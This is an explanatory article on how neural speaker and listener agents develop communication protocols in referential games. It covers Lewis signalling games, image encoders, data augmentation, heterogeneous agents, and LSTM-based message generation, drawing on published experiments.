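# How neural speaker and listener agents learn a communication protocol from scratch

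## What it means for two networks to invent a protocol

Emergent communication is a branch of AI research in which neural networks learn to pass information to one another without being taught how. Researchers give two or more networks a task that one of them can solve only with information another one has. They connect the networks by a link that carries symbols that have no meaning at first, and train them to succeed at the task. Some researchers study these systems for clues about the origins of human language, others to build machines that can cooperate through language.

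The most common task is the discrimination game, which many papers call a referential game. Suppose there are four symbols, A, B, C and D. A first network receives a photograph of a red cup and outputs one symbol, say C. A second network receives the C and three photographs in random order: the red cup, a blue cup and a red shoe. It has to pick the photograph the first network received, and the C is its only clue. If it picks the red cup, both networks get a reward of 1, and otherwise 0. Training then adjusts the numbers inside both networks to make rewarded choices more likely, and the next round begins with another photograph. At the start, the first network's choice of C is arbitrary and the second network guesses, so it is right one time in three. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, stress that messages take on meaning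 only through these repeated trials.

The speaker is the network that sees the red cup, and the listener is the one that has to pick (many papers call them "sender" and "receiver"). The red cup is the target, the blue cup and the red shoe are distractors, and the three photographs together are the candidates. A symbol is one item from a fixed, finite set called the vocabulary. A message is what the speaker sends in one turn. Here it is a single symbol, but in other systems it is a sequence of symbols.

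A discrete channel, which carries only symbols, links the speaker and the listener. This restriction keeps the two networks separate. As Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, if the speaker could send a list of real-valued numbers, the pair would amount to one large network with the message as one more internal layer.

The two networks end up with a protocol, a shared mapping from situations to messages and from messages to responses. Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Language Evolution with Deep Learning*, describe it as implicit in the speaker's internal numbers, so an onlooker has to reconstruct it by seeing which messages follow which inputs.

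### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the basic form of this situation in 1969. As Skyrms recounts in *Signals* (2008), a state occurs at random, the speaker sees it and sends a signal, and the listener sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has exactly one right act, and both players get the same payoff. The smallest version has two states, two signals and two acts. For example, the state could be the face of a fair coin, the signals A and B, and the acts "call heads" and "call tails".

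A strategy, in the definition that *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015) uses, is a complete plan of action for a player. The speaker's plan has to say what to send on heads and what to send on tails, which makes four possible plans. The listener's has to say what to call on A and what to call on B, which makes another four. There are therefore 16 pairs, and it is easy to work out what share of rounds each of them wins:

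| Speaker's plan | A: heads, B: tails | A: tails, B: heads | Always heads | Always tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads: A, tails: B | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Heads: B, tails: A | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always A | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always B | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two pairs of strategies always succeed, and Lewis called these signalling systems. Twelve pairs succeed half the time, and in each of these the speaker ignores its input, the listener ignores the message, or both.

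Skyrms observes that the signals in the two pairs that always fail carry as much information as those in a signalling system. An eavesdropper who knew the speaker's plan could name the face of the coin every time, but the listener responds to each signal with the wrong act. Each failing pair combines the speaker from one signalling system with the listener from the other. So if two pairs learned to play perfectly but with opposite codes, they would score zero after swapping partners, which is worse than guessing.

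A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Both signalling systems are Nash equilibria. So are the four pairs in the bottom right of the table, called pooling equilibria, where the speaker always sends the same symbol and the listener always makes the same call. The speaker gains nothing by making the symbols informative if the listener ignores them, and the listener gains nothing by attending to symbols that carry no information. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, a pooling pair that always sends A and always calls heads wins 90% of its rounds without communicating anything.

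With three states, the agents can settle on a code that only partly works. Suppose a spinner lands on red, green or blue, and the agents have three symbols and three possible calls. The speaker sends A for both red and green, sends B for blue, and never uses C. The listener calls red on A and blue on B or C. The pair wins two rounds in three and always misses green. The speaker can't fix this alone, because no symbol makes the listener call green. The listener could call green on A, but would then miss red. This is called partial pooling, where some states have their own symbol and others share one. It is one reason trial and error can stall before reaching a perfect code.

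More than one code can achieve perfect success. If both players relabel the symbols of a signalling system in the same way, the payoff stays the same, so a reward for success cannot favour one perfect code over another. The coin has two perfect codes, the spinner has six, and a game with ten states, signals and acts has 10!, or 3,628,800. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Lewis Signaling Games*, Lewis introduced the games for this reason, to model meaning that is purely conventional.

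Skyrms describes a very simple learner for which early luck settles which symbol comes to stand for heads and which for tails. The speaker has one urn for heads and one for tails, each holding a ball marked A and a ball marked B. The listener has an urn for each symbol, holding a "heads" ball and a "tails" ball. Both players draw at random, and after a success each puts back the ball it drew and adds another of the same kind. Suppose the coin lands heads, the speaker draws A and the listener draws "heads". The listener will now answer the next A with "heads" two times in three. If the coin then lands tails, A would succeed only one time in three, while B would still succeed one time in two, so B is now favoured as the symbol for tails. Skyrms reports a proof that in this smallest game such learners reach a signalling system with probability one. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*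 (2025) still starts from the same two-state game and the same urns.

### What "from scratch" excludes

The claim that a protocol emerges from scratch is fairly narrow. For Lazaridou and Baroni, it means that the symbols begin with "no ex-ante semantics nor pre-specified usage rules". This rules out a table in which a programmer assigns A to red things and B to blue things.

Boldt and Mortensen also exclude systems whose communication simply results from training on human language. They give the emergent properties of pre-trained language models as an example. By that criterion, two chatbots that drift from English into a private shorthand would not count as inventing a protocol, because they started with a vocabulary and most of its meanings.

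The experimenter still chooses the number of symbols, the maximum message length, which agent speaks, the network architectures and what earns a reward. These choices shape the protocol. For instance, a small vocabulary with short messages forces the speaker to compress. Rita and colleagues advise against also rewarding agents for a tidy, language-like structure. That seems right, because the experimenter could then no longer tell whether the need to communicate would have produced that structure by itself.

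### Kinds of game

Games differ most in what the listener has to do with the message. In a discrimination game, the listener picks the target from a set of candidates, so the message only has to distinguish the target from the others. For a red cup shown with a green tree and a blue car, "red" is enough, but if the other candidates are a blue cup and a red shoe, the message must convey both colour and shape.

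In a reconstruction game, the listener sees no candidates. It must output the target's properties, such as its colour, shape and style, from the message alone, and it has to guess anything the speaker leaves out. Denamganaï and Walker (2020), in *ReferentialGym*, call discrimination games discriminative and reconstruction games generative, and note that a generative game is implicitly a discriminative one in which every possible object is a candidate. With three colours and four shapes, there are always 12 candidates. The drawback is that somebody has to define the properties in advance, which is easy for coloured shapes and hard for photographs. Rita and colleagues cite not needing such a list as an advantage of discrimination games.

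Denamganaï and Walker also separate games by whether the speaker sees the distractors. If it does, it can send a comparison. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that a speaker and listener shown the same two pictures might need as few as two symbols, even if the pictures come from 500 categories of object, because they could compare average brightness in patches of the images. A speaker that sees only the target can't make such comparisons, so its message has to distinguish the target from distractors it hasn't seen. This pushes it towards describing the target itself.

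In other tasks the listener acts over many steps and may send messages of its own. For example, a speaker that sees a whole map might help a listener that sees only its immediate surroundings reach a goal. Brandizzi (2023), in *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication*, distinguishes games in which communication is the goal from those in which it assists some other goal. This distinction affects whether a good score shows that the agents communicated. In a discrimination game with randomly drawn targets, a listener can beat chance only by using information from the message, whereas an agent that moves about in a world may do quite well while ignoring its partner.

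### The machinery inside the agents

A neural network is a function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, and passes the output to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. Training means changing the weights.

A photograph is already a list of numbers, with one or more for each pixel, but a symbol has to be converted into one. The simplest way is to use a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the symbol's own position and 0 everywhere else. In a vocabulary of four symbols, for example, C is (0, 0, 1, 0). One-hot vectors identify symbols but don't make any two more alike than any other two. Multiplying a one-hot vector by a table of weights selects one row of the table. That row is the symbol's embedding, the vector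 the network uses to represent it. Training changes the weights, so the embeddings of symbols with similar uses can become more similar. Networks also form embeddings of objects and whole messages.

A network that has to choose outputs a score for each option, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three photographs become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

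The loss measures how bad the output was. For a choice with a known right answer, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right option. Here the loss is 0.41 if the target is the first photograph and 2.41 if it is the third.

The gradient says, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight grew a little. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

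new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Backpropagation computes all these gradients in one pass, from the loss back through the layers to the input. The first step finds the gradient on each score, which is the probability the option got minus the probability it should have got. With the first photograph as the target, the gradients on the three scores are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. Subtracting them from the scores would raise the target's probability from 0.67 to 0.77. In a real network, the pass continues from the scores back to the weights that produced them.

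Backpropagation works because every operation inside a network is smooth, so a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. But the channel between the speaker and listener is discrete. A small change in one of the speaker's weights either leaves the message unchanged or replaces one symbol with another, such as C with D, so ordinary backpropagation cannot carry the listener's error back to the speaker.

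### Before and after deep learning

Simulated agents were agreeing on codes well before any of them used deep networks. *Progress in the Simulation of Emergent Communication and Language*, by Wagner, Reggia and colleagues, describes a simulation John Batali published in 1998, in which 30 small recurrent networks came to express 100 meanings in strings of four letters, with "cdab" for "you happy" and "bab" for "you sad". Luc Steels had agents start with empty lexicons, point at objects and invent words for their features. Batali's networks trained on one another's utterances, and Hurford states in *Expression/Induction models of language evolution* that communicative success did not drive models of that kind. Success did drive Steels's models, as he explains in *The synthetic modeling of language origins*, because agents use a word more when it works, which makes it work better. Boldt and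 Mortensen caution that methods from before deep learning tend to have strong built-in biases, which limit the languages that can emerge. Generic deep networks trained mostly by reward took over from 2016, some of them playing with photographs, and *Emergent Language* (2024), by Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, reviewed 181 publications on the subject. The speaker and listener in *Emergent Communication at Scale* (2022), by Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, are a good example from those years to examine in detail, since they play the plain discrimination game on large collections of photographs with as many as 1,024 candidates in a round.

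## How each agent encodes what it sees

Before the speaker can choose a symbol, it has to turn the photograph of the red cup into an embedding, and the listener has to do the same with every candidate. Each agent does this with its perception module, or encoder. The encoder's input can be a list of attributes, features from a network already trained on another task, or raw pixels. The less processed the input, the more the agents have to learn about seeing while they learn to communicate.

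### Attributes, features and pixels

An attribute vector lists an object's properties as numbers. With three colours and four shapes, a red cup could be (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), a one-hot vector for red followed by one for cup. A blue cup would be (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), with the same last four numbers. The agents therefore don't have to learn which properties matter, which values they can take, or that colour and shape vary separately, and they never have to deal with shadows or backgrounds. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, say such inputs are appealing partly because they make it easy to spot when agents cheat. Chaabouni and colleagues object that these worlds rarely hold more than a few thousand objects, and that the vectors are already compositional, which matters when studying where structure in the messages comes from.

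Pretrained features come from a network that has already learned to process photographs. Many such networks are convolutional, meaning they slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. Early filters typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these responses to detect textures, parts and whole objects. Researchers give the agents the numbers from one of the last layers, and usually freeze the network so that its weights stay fixed during the game. The agents then start with a visual system in which two photographs of dogs tend to have similar vectors. As Dessì and colleagues point out, if the network learned from labelled photographs, the agents also depend on a large amount of human annotation.

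When the agents receive raw pixels, the visual network starts from random weights and learns only by playing the game. A 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph of a cup is a list of 150,528 numbers, and moving the cup slightly to the left changes many of them. A convolutional architecture helps somewhat, because its filters respond to an edge in the same way wherever it appears. But training from pixels still takes a lot of computation. One training run took Dessì and colleagues about 16 hours on 16 graphics processors, whereas Chaabouni and colleagues, who used pretrained features, could run most of their experiments within a day on one.

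### The encoder in the running example

Chaabouni and colleagues resize each photograph, crop it to the central 224 by 224 pixels and standardise its colours. They then pass it through a frozen ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network with shortcuts that carry information past some layers. The output is a vector of 2,048 numbers, about a seventieth as many as in the cropped image. The speaker and the listener use the same network, and each has its own trainable layers after it.

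This ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, using a method called BYOL ("bootstrap your own latent"). BYOL makes two altered versions of a photograph, for example by cropping it differently and shifting its colours. One network receives the first version and learns to predict the embedding that a second network, a slowly updated copy of the first, gives to the other version. BYOL uses no labels, so the agents don't inherit human category names. They do inherit an encoder that was trained on the same collection they later communicate about, and that gives similar vectors to different versions of one photograph.

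During training, the speaker and listener see exactly the same target image. To test how much the agents rely on this, Chaabouni and colleagues added different random noise to each agent's inputs after training. Accuracy for single speaker-listener pairs dropped by 18.9% on ImageNet and by 37.9% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

Later work uses this design. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025) keeps the frozen BYOL network and its 2,048 outputs. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) uses a smaller network, ResNet-18, and compares two ways of reading out its last grid of features. Averaging over all positions discards information about where things are in the picture, while flattening the grid into one long list keeps that information.

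### Two symbols or fifty-eight

An early experiment with photographs shows how strongly the layers after a frozen network can affect the protocol. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, used 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, apple and car, with 100 ImageNet photographs of each. In each game, both agents saw the same two photographs of different concepts. The speaker always saw the target first, while the listener saw the photographs in random order. The speaker sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100.

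The photographs first went through VGG, a frozen convolutional network trained to label ImageNet pictures. The agents received either the 4,096 numbers from its second-to-last layer or the 1,000 label probabilities from its last. A trainable layer in each agent then converted these into 50 numbers per photograph.

Lazaridou and colleagues built two speakers. The "agnostic" speaker joins the two lists end to end and computes a score for every symbol from all 100 numbers. The "informed" speaker combines the lists position by position, using filters. For example, a filter with the weights 1 and −1 subtracts the distractor's list from the target's. If the target's list begins 0.9, 0.2 and the distractor's begins 0.1, 0.2, the result begins 0.8, 0, because the photographs differ in the first number and match in the second. The informed speaker learns 20 such filters, applies each to all 50 positions,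 and merges the results into scores for the symbols.

Both speakers succeeded in 99 to 100% of test games, but the agnostic speaker used only 2 symbols with either vocabulary. The informed speaker used all 10 symbols in the small vocabulary and 38 or 58 of the 100 in the large one, depending on which VGG layer it received.

Two symbols can be enough because the listener sees both photographs and only has to learn which one is meant. Lazaridou and colleagues thought that the two symbols roughly stood for living and non-living things. To win 99% of games, though, the speaker has to take the distractor into account, for instance by sending one symbol when the target is the more animal-like photograph and the other when it is the less animal-like one. If each symbol named a fixed class, two random photographs would fall into the same class at least half the time, the listener would have to guess,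 and the pair could win only about 75% of its games.

One comparison of this kind is enough to win nearly every game, and using a third symbol earns no extra reward. The agnostic speaker could in principle compute everything the informed one does, but nothing in its layout connects the seventh number of the target with the seventh number of the distractor. It has to learn each such connection separately, and it can stop once one comparison works. The informed speaker has comparisons at all 50 positions from the start, and different positions can raise the scores of different symbols. This is the likely explanation, and it fits the informed speaker's faster learning. Lazaridou and colleagues offer the bias towards position-by-position comparison as an intuition and don't test it separately.

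To test whether the extra symbols were synonyms, the researchers tabulated how often the speaker used each symbol for each pair of photographs and estimated how many independent patterns the table contained. The estimate was about 50, whereas two groups of synonyms would have produced only one or two.

In a second version of the game, the agents saw different photographs of the same two concepts. If the target was a dog, the speaker might see a Chihuahua and the listener a Boston terrier. The aim was to stop the agents from relying on details of a particular picture. To measure whether symbols followed general categories, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the concepts by the symbol the speaker used for them most often. The purity of the grouping is the share of concepts that belong to the commonest category in their group, out of 20 categories such as animal or vehicle. They also computed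 the purity that shuffled symbols would give. With the 4,096-number features, the results were:

| Speaker and vocabulary | Photographs | Symbols used | Success | Purity | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, 100 | Same | 38 | 100% | 41% | 23 |
| Informed, 100 | Different | 43 | 100% | 45% | 21 |
| Informed, 10 | Same | 10 | 100% | 32% | 17 |
| Informed, 10 | Different | 10 | 100% | 37% | 19 |
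| Agnostic, 100 | Same | 2 | 99% | 19% | 15 |
| Agnostic, 100 | Different | 2 | 92% | 23% | 7 |
| Agnostic, 10 | Same | 2 | 99% | 21% | 15 |
| Agnostic, 10 | Different | 3 | 98% | 28% | 12 |

Purity rose in all four settings, which Lazaridou and colleagues took as a sign that the agents now had to coordinate on general properties. But the margin over chance, shown in the last column, shrank in three of the four settings, which weakens that interpretation.

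### Agents that can talk about noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt both games with the informed speaker and examined the agents' embeddings instead of their symbols. They expected these embeddings to preserve the similarities between pictures in VGG's representations, since VGG already separates the concepts well.

VGG's vectors have 4,096 numbers and the agents' have far fewer, so they can't be compared number by number. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, instead measures how similar the vectors for every pair of pictures in a set are within one network, does the same in the other network, and computes the correlation between the two lists of similarities. Bouchacourt and Baroni used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, and Spearman's correlation,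 which depends only on rank order.

Suppose the speaker's similarities are 0.9 for the red cup and the blue cup, 0.4 for the red cup and the red shoe, and 0.1 for the blue cup and the red shoe. If the listener's similarities for the same pairs are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, the pairs rank in the same order and the score is 1. If the similarities between the input features are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2, the first two pairs swap ranks and the speaker's score against the input is 0.5.

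In the game with identical photographs, 96 of 100 training runs succeeded. In these runs, the speaker's and listener's encodings had a similarity of 0.98 to each other but only 0.33 to the VGG features. In the four failed runs, the two agents' encodings were much less similar to each other (0.39) and stayed closer to the VGG features (0.58 for the speaker and 0.42 for the listener).

Photographs of the same concept became less alike in the speaker's encoding. Their average similarity, in standardised units, fell from 1.94 in the input to 0.57 in the speaker. The similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. This counts against the explanation that the agents, which never had to tell one dog from another, had stopped distinguishing dogs and kept only the concept, because that would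 have made photographs of the same concept more alike.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the inputs with random noise vectors. Agents trained on identical photographs picked the correct vector out of two 95% of the time, and agents trained on differing photographs did so 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For more than 99% of noise pairs, the speaker's preferred symbol changed when the target and distractor swapped roles, which suggests that the symbols encoded a comparison between the two inputs.

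They conclude that the agents had extracted no concept-level information. The noise result alone can't establish that. A rule such as "pick the one with the larger seventh number" works on any two lists of numbers, including noise, even if the seventh number happens to measure how dog-like a photograph is. The avocados and the telephone are stronger evidence. So is the drop in success from 100% to 72% when agents trained on identical photographs had to play with differing ones, which means that much of their success depended on details of the shared pictures.

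Training on differing photographs helped only somewhat, raising the agents' scores against the input to 0.40 for the speaker and 0.37 for the listener. Only 19 of 100 runs succeeded, and the best of them reached 83% on new photographs, so this version of the game is much harder than one would expect from the 100% in the earlier experiment.

### Different crops and colours

Another drawback of showing the agents different photographs of one concept is that somebody first has to sort the photographs by concept. Dessì and colleagues avoided this by making two altered versions of a single photograph, a technique called data augmentation. They cropped and resized the photograph, changed its colours and blurred it, using different random settings for the speaker and the listener. The speaker might see the left half of the red cup in orange light while the listener has to find a blurred close-up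 of its handle.

Their agents learned from raw pixels, each through a ResNet-50 with random initial weights. The speaker saw only the target and sent one of 2,048 symbols, and the listener chose from 128 candidates, so guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time. In half of the experiments the agents shared one visual network, and in the other half each had its own. After training, they played on unaltered photographs, on photographs from 80 categories they had not met in training, and on pictures made of random pixels:

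| Training | Visual networks | Photographs | New categories | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical views | Separate | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Identical views | Shared | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Altered views | Separate | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |
| Altered views | Shared | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% |

This speaker doesn't see the distractors, so it can't compare the target with them. The agents with identical views must have found another shortcut, and Dessì and colleagues suggest that the symbols may have described low-level details such as the intensity of particular pixels. That works whenever both agents receive the same pixels, whatever the picture shows. Sharing a network makes it easier still, because the listener then has access to any odd numerical feature the speaker uses, in exactly the same form. When the agents shared a network, the symbols had no significant relation to the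 categories of the photographs.

Cropping a view moves its pixel details and shifting the colour changes their values, so the agents can't rely on those details and have to encode features that both changes leave intact. Altering the views this way lowers accuracy by about ten points on photographs and nearly twenty on new categories.

The fall to 0.8% on noise is less conclusive than it looks. Dessì and colleagues also tested the informed speaker with a pretrained ResNet-50 and 127 distractors. It stayed at chance on noise even without augmentation, although it reached only 31.2% on photographs. This is possibly because a network trained on photographs gives nearly the same features to every picture of random pixels, so the agents cannot tell the pictures apart. Bouchacourt and Baroni fed in their noise after the visual network, so their agents did not face this problem.

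Two other results support augmentation more strongly. When Dessì and colleagues altered the test photographs too, agents trained on identical views fell to 1.9% with separate networks and 0.9% with a shared one, while agents trained on altered views still scored 65.6% and 64.4%. The researchers also froze the speaker's visual network after the game and trained a simple classifier on its output to name the objects in ImageNet photographs. The classifier's accuracy was 59 to 60% when the agents had trained on altered views and less than 5% when they had trained on identical ones.

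The idea of altering the views comes from contrastive learning, a way of training visual networks without labels. SimCLR, a well-known version, makes two altered copies of every photograph in a batch. It trains a network to give similar vectors to copies of the same photograph and dissimilar vectors to copies of different ones. The discrimination game has almost the same structure. The listener must make its embedding of the speaker's symbol similar to its embedding of the target and dissimilar to its embeddings of the distractors. Unlike the speaker and listener, SimCLR's two branches use the same network, play identical roles and exchange continuous vectors.

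Without alterations, SimCLR's task would be trivial, because one network gives identical outputs for identical inputs. The game would still require the agents to learn something, because the speaker has only 2,048 symbols for more than a million photographs and can't send its whole output. As the table shows, what they learn may have little to do with objects. The similarity between the two methods also explains why the game trains a visual network so well. In the same classification test, SimCLR's features reached 60.6%, barely more than the features of agents trained only to identify photographs for each other.

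### When the agents' eyes differ

All the agents described so far had encoders of the same design. Two robots from different manufacturers would have encoders of different designs, and even small differences in training can make networks represent the same scene quite differently.

In *Mutual Influence between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) deliberately gave agents different perceptual biases. They first trained convolutional networks to classify 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four sizes and four shapes. To create a colour bias, they gave a network partial credit for confusing objects of the same colour, and they created size and shape biases in the same way. They then froze the networks and used them to process what the agents saw in a communication game with three-symbol messages.

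The agents mostly communicated the attributes that their encoders made easy to distinguish. On average, messages removed 87% of the uncertainty about an attribute the encoders favoured and 47% of the uncertainty about the others. When only one agent had a bias, the bias affected the messages more if that agent was the speaker. Even the ordinary network strongly favoured colour. Its similarities between objects followed colour (0.63) far more closely than size (0.10) or shape (0.06). Communication also affected the encoders. When Ohmer and colleagues let a listener's visual network keep learning during the game, it came to represent more accurately the attributes that the speaker talked about.

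Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023), in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, paired agents built on seven widely used networks. Some were convolutional and others were transformers, which cut a picture into patches and learn how much each patch should draw on the others. Most had learned from ImageNet labels, one without labels and one from a different collection of photographs. The networks stayed frozen while small layers on top of them learned to communicate. When the listener chose among 64 candidates, pairs with the same network reached 99.3% accuracy and pairs with different networks reached 95.3%.

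These pairs, though, used a continuous channel, exchanging vectors of 16 real numbers. When the agents instead used a single symbol from a vocabulary of 256, accuracy fell to 78.2% for matching networks and 71.1% for different ones. The gap was wider on categories new to the agents, with 43.2% accuracy for matching networks and 29.1% for different ones.

Part of this success comes from the pretrained features. Mahaut and colleagues sorted the photographs into clusters by their features alone. The speaker sent the number of the target's cluster, and the listener picked a random candidate from that cluster. When both used the same network, this succeeded 49.8% of the time without training in communication. When they used different networks, it did hardly better than chance, although the researchers tried several ways of matching one network's clusters to the other's.

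In the continuous version, all pairs performed at chance on pictures of noise. Augmentation had been very useful for agents learning from pixels, but here it lowered accuracy, from 98.6% to 90.2% for matching networks with 64-number messages. Mahaut and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks already ignore low-level details, so altered views make the game harder without teaching the agents anything. This would also explain why augmentation helped the agents learning from pixels, whose visual networks still had to learn what to ignore.

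Mahaut and colleagues found no significant link between how similarly two networks represented pictures and how well they communicated. Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, found that communication did get worse as the agents' representations became less similar, in a game with no shared reward and no feedback on whether the other agent understood. Their agents take turns proposing a sequence of five symbols for a photograph that both see in slightly different crops. The listener produces its own sequence and estimates how well each sequence explains the visual features it sees. If the proposal explains them better, the listener accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts the proposal with a probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods, so a proposal half as likely has an even chance. The listener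 then trains on the sequence it kept.

One agent always used DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. Its partner used the same network, a smaller DINOv2, or MAE, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. In representational similarity analysis, these three encoders scored 1.00, 0.42 and 0.07 against the first agent's encoder. Ochiai and colleagues then tested how often a sequence from one agent picked out the right photograph from ten in the other agent's embedding space. The averages, in the same order, were 75.5%, 62.0% and 35.5%, with chance at 10%.

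The pair with the smaller DINOv2 shared 39% fewer sequences than the identical pair, but each sequence still covered a similarly narrow range of photographs. When DINOv2 was paired with MAE, the agents shared far fewer sequences, which covered broader and more mixed sets of photographs. The protocol also fit the DINOv2 agent's embeddings better than the MAE agent's. Given a photograph and ten sequences, the DINOv2 agent's embeddings matched the photograph to the MAE agent's sequence 70.3% of the time, while the MAE agent's embeddings matched it to the DINOv2 agent's sequence only 47.7% of the time.

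These figures come from three pairings, each trained three times, which is too few to establish a general law. They are still compatible with the earlier result. Most of the networks that Mahaut and colleagues paired had learned to name the same ImageNet categories, and a shared training signal pushed both agents towards whatever worked for the pair. The agents in the 2026 experiment had only their own features to judge by, so a distinction that only one encoder drew had little chance of entering the protocol.

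## How the speaker produces a message

Once the speaker has an embedding of the red cup, it turns the embedding into a message, which for the simplest speaker is a single symbol. The speaker computes a score for every symbol in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, for example 0.6 for C, 0.2 for B and 0.1 each for A and D. These probabilities are the speaker's policy for this cup, and it draws its symbol at random according to them.

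*NeLLCom-Lex* (2025) uses a one-symbol speaker to name colours, although its agents learn the colour words from examples before they start to play. A one-symbol speaker can distinguish only as many things as it has symbols. Many speakers therefore send several symbols in a row.

### One symbol after another

Speakers that send sequences are usually recurrent networks. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers called its state and updates it at every step, always with the same weights:

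new state = f(old state, latest input)

The speaker's latest input is the symbol it has just sent. Its state has to hold all the information the speaker still needs about the photograph and the message so far.

Chaabouni and colleagues use a recurrent network called an LSTM (long short-term memory). Its state has two halves: a hidden state, which the rest of the speaker reads, and a cell state, which serves as a longer memory. At each step the LSTM computes numbers between 0 and 1, called gates, that set how much of the cell state to keep and how much new information to add. A gate close to 1 keeps a number almost unchanged, so information about the photograph can last until the end of the message. The speaker works like this:

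1. The frozen ResNet-50 turns the photograph into 2,048 numbers.
2. A trainable layer converts these into 512 numbers. Half of them become the first hidden state and half the first cell state.
3. The LSTM receives the embedding of a start symbol, which only marks the beginning, and computes a new state.
4. A layer called the policy head converts the 256 numbers of the hidden state into 20 scores, one for each symbol in the vocabulary. A softmax turns them into probabilities.
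5. The speaker draws a symbol. The symbol's embedding, a list of ten numbers, becomes the LSTM's next input, and the LSTM computes the next state.
6. The speaker repeats the last two steps until the message has ten symbols.

The speaker has to feed each symbol it draws back into its LSTM because the draw is random. Suppose AB and BA are equally good messages for the red cup. Before the first draw, the LSTM's state only encodes that A and B are equally likely. If the LSTM never received the first symbol, it couldn't choose the second symbol based on the first, and half of its messages would be AA or BB.

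The speaker receives the photograph only once, before it produces the first symbol. Based on the layer sizes, the speaker has about 1.3 million trainable weights, and four fifths of them are in the layer that converts the photograph into the first state.

A second output layer, the value head, reads the same hidden state and predicts the reward the pair will get. Training uses this prediction as a baseline for whether a round went better or worse than expected. The listener never receives the prediction, and it has no direct effect on the message.

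During training the speaker picks each symbol at random according to the probabilities it assigns, because it has to try other symbols to learn whether they work better. In testing it always picks the most likely symbol, so it sends the same message every time it sees a given photograph. When messages are long, the speaker often sends a different message in training than it would in testing. If its most likely symbol has a probability of 0.9 at each of ten steps, it sends the message made up of those symbols in only about 35% of training rounds.

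Choosing the most likely symbol at each step doesn't always produce the most likely message. Suppose the first symbol is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, two symbols each have probability 0.5, while after B one symbol has probability 0.9. The speaker starts with A and produces a message with probability 0.30, although the best message starting with B has probability 0.36.

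Many other speakers can end a message early by sampling a stop symbol. The fixed-length design is still in use, however, and *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* reuses this LSTM speaker.

### Ten trillion messages

With 20 symbols and ten positions, there are 20^10 possible messages, or about 10 trillion. ImageNet has about 1.4 million photographs, so there are roughly seven million possible messages for each photograph. Five positions would be enough to give every photograph its own message, since 20^5 is 3.2 million. Chaabouni and colleagues deliberately allowed many more messages than they needed, whereas earlier experimenters had often kept the number low to push agents towards a systematic code.

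A speaker could also get 1.4 million messages from 1.4 million symbols and a single position. This channel could carry the same information as a sequence of symbols, but learning to use it would be very different. The policy head in the running example has 256 weights for each symbol, so it has 5,120 weights for 20 symbols and would need about 360 million for 1.4 million symbols. The red cup and the red shoe would also have unrelated symbols, so what the agents learned about one symbol would not help them with the other. In a sequence, the two messages can share a symbol, for example AC and AD, and every round with the red cup then gives the agents practice with the A in the message for the shoe. However, the agents don't have to share symbols in this way, and could just as well settle on AC for the cup and DB for the shoe.

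Success in the game is a poor guide to the best combination of vocabulary size and message length. In *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (2020), agents reached at least 95% accuracy with every combination of 6, 13 or 27 symbols and a maximum length of 3, 5 or 10. In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) instead measured how statistically similar the messages were to human language. They trained a small language model on the agents' messages, then on a limited amount of human text, and tested how well it predicted more of that text. They ran more than a thousand trials, with vocabularies of 10 to 30,000 symbols and messages of up to 40 symbols. Vocabularies of about 1,000 to 10,000 symbols did best, and the best system had 9,721 symbols and 16 positions per message. Of eight earlier systems they had surveyed, only one had a vocabulary of more than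 70 symbols. The result makes sense if a symbol in these messages corresponds to a word rather than a letter, but it doesn't show that a large vocabulary helps agents do their task.

### Thirty-one messages for 363 concepts

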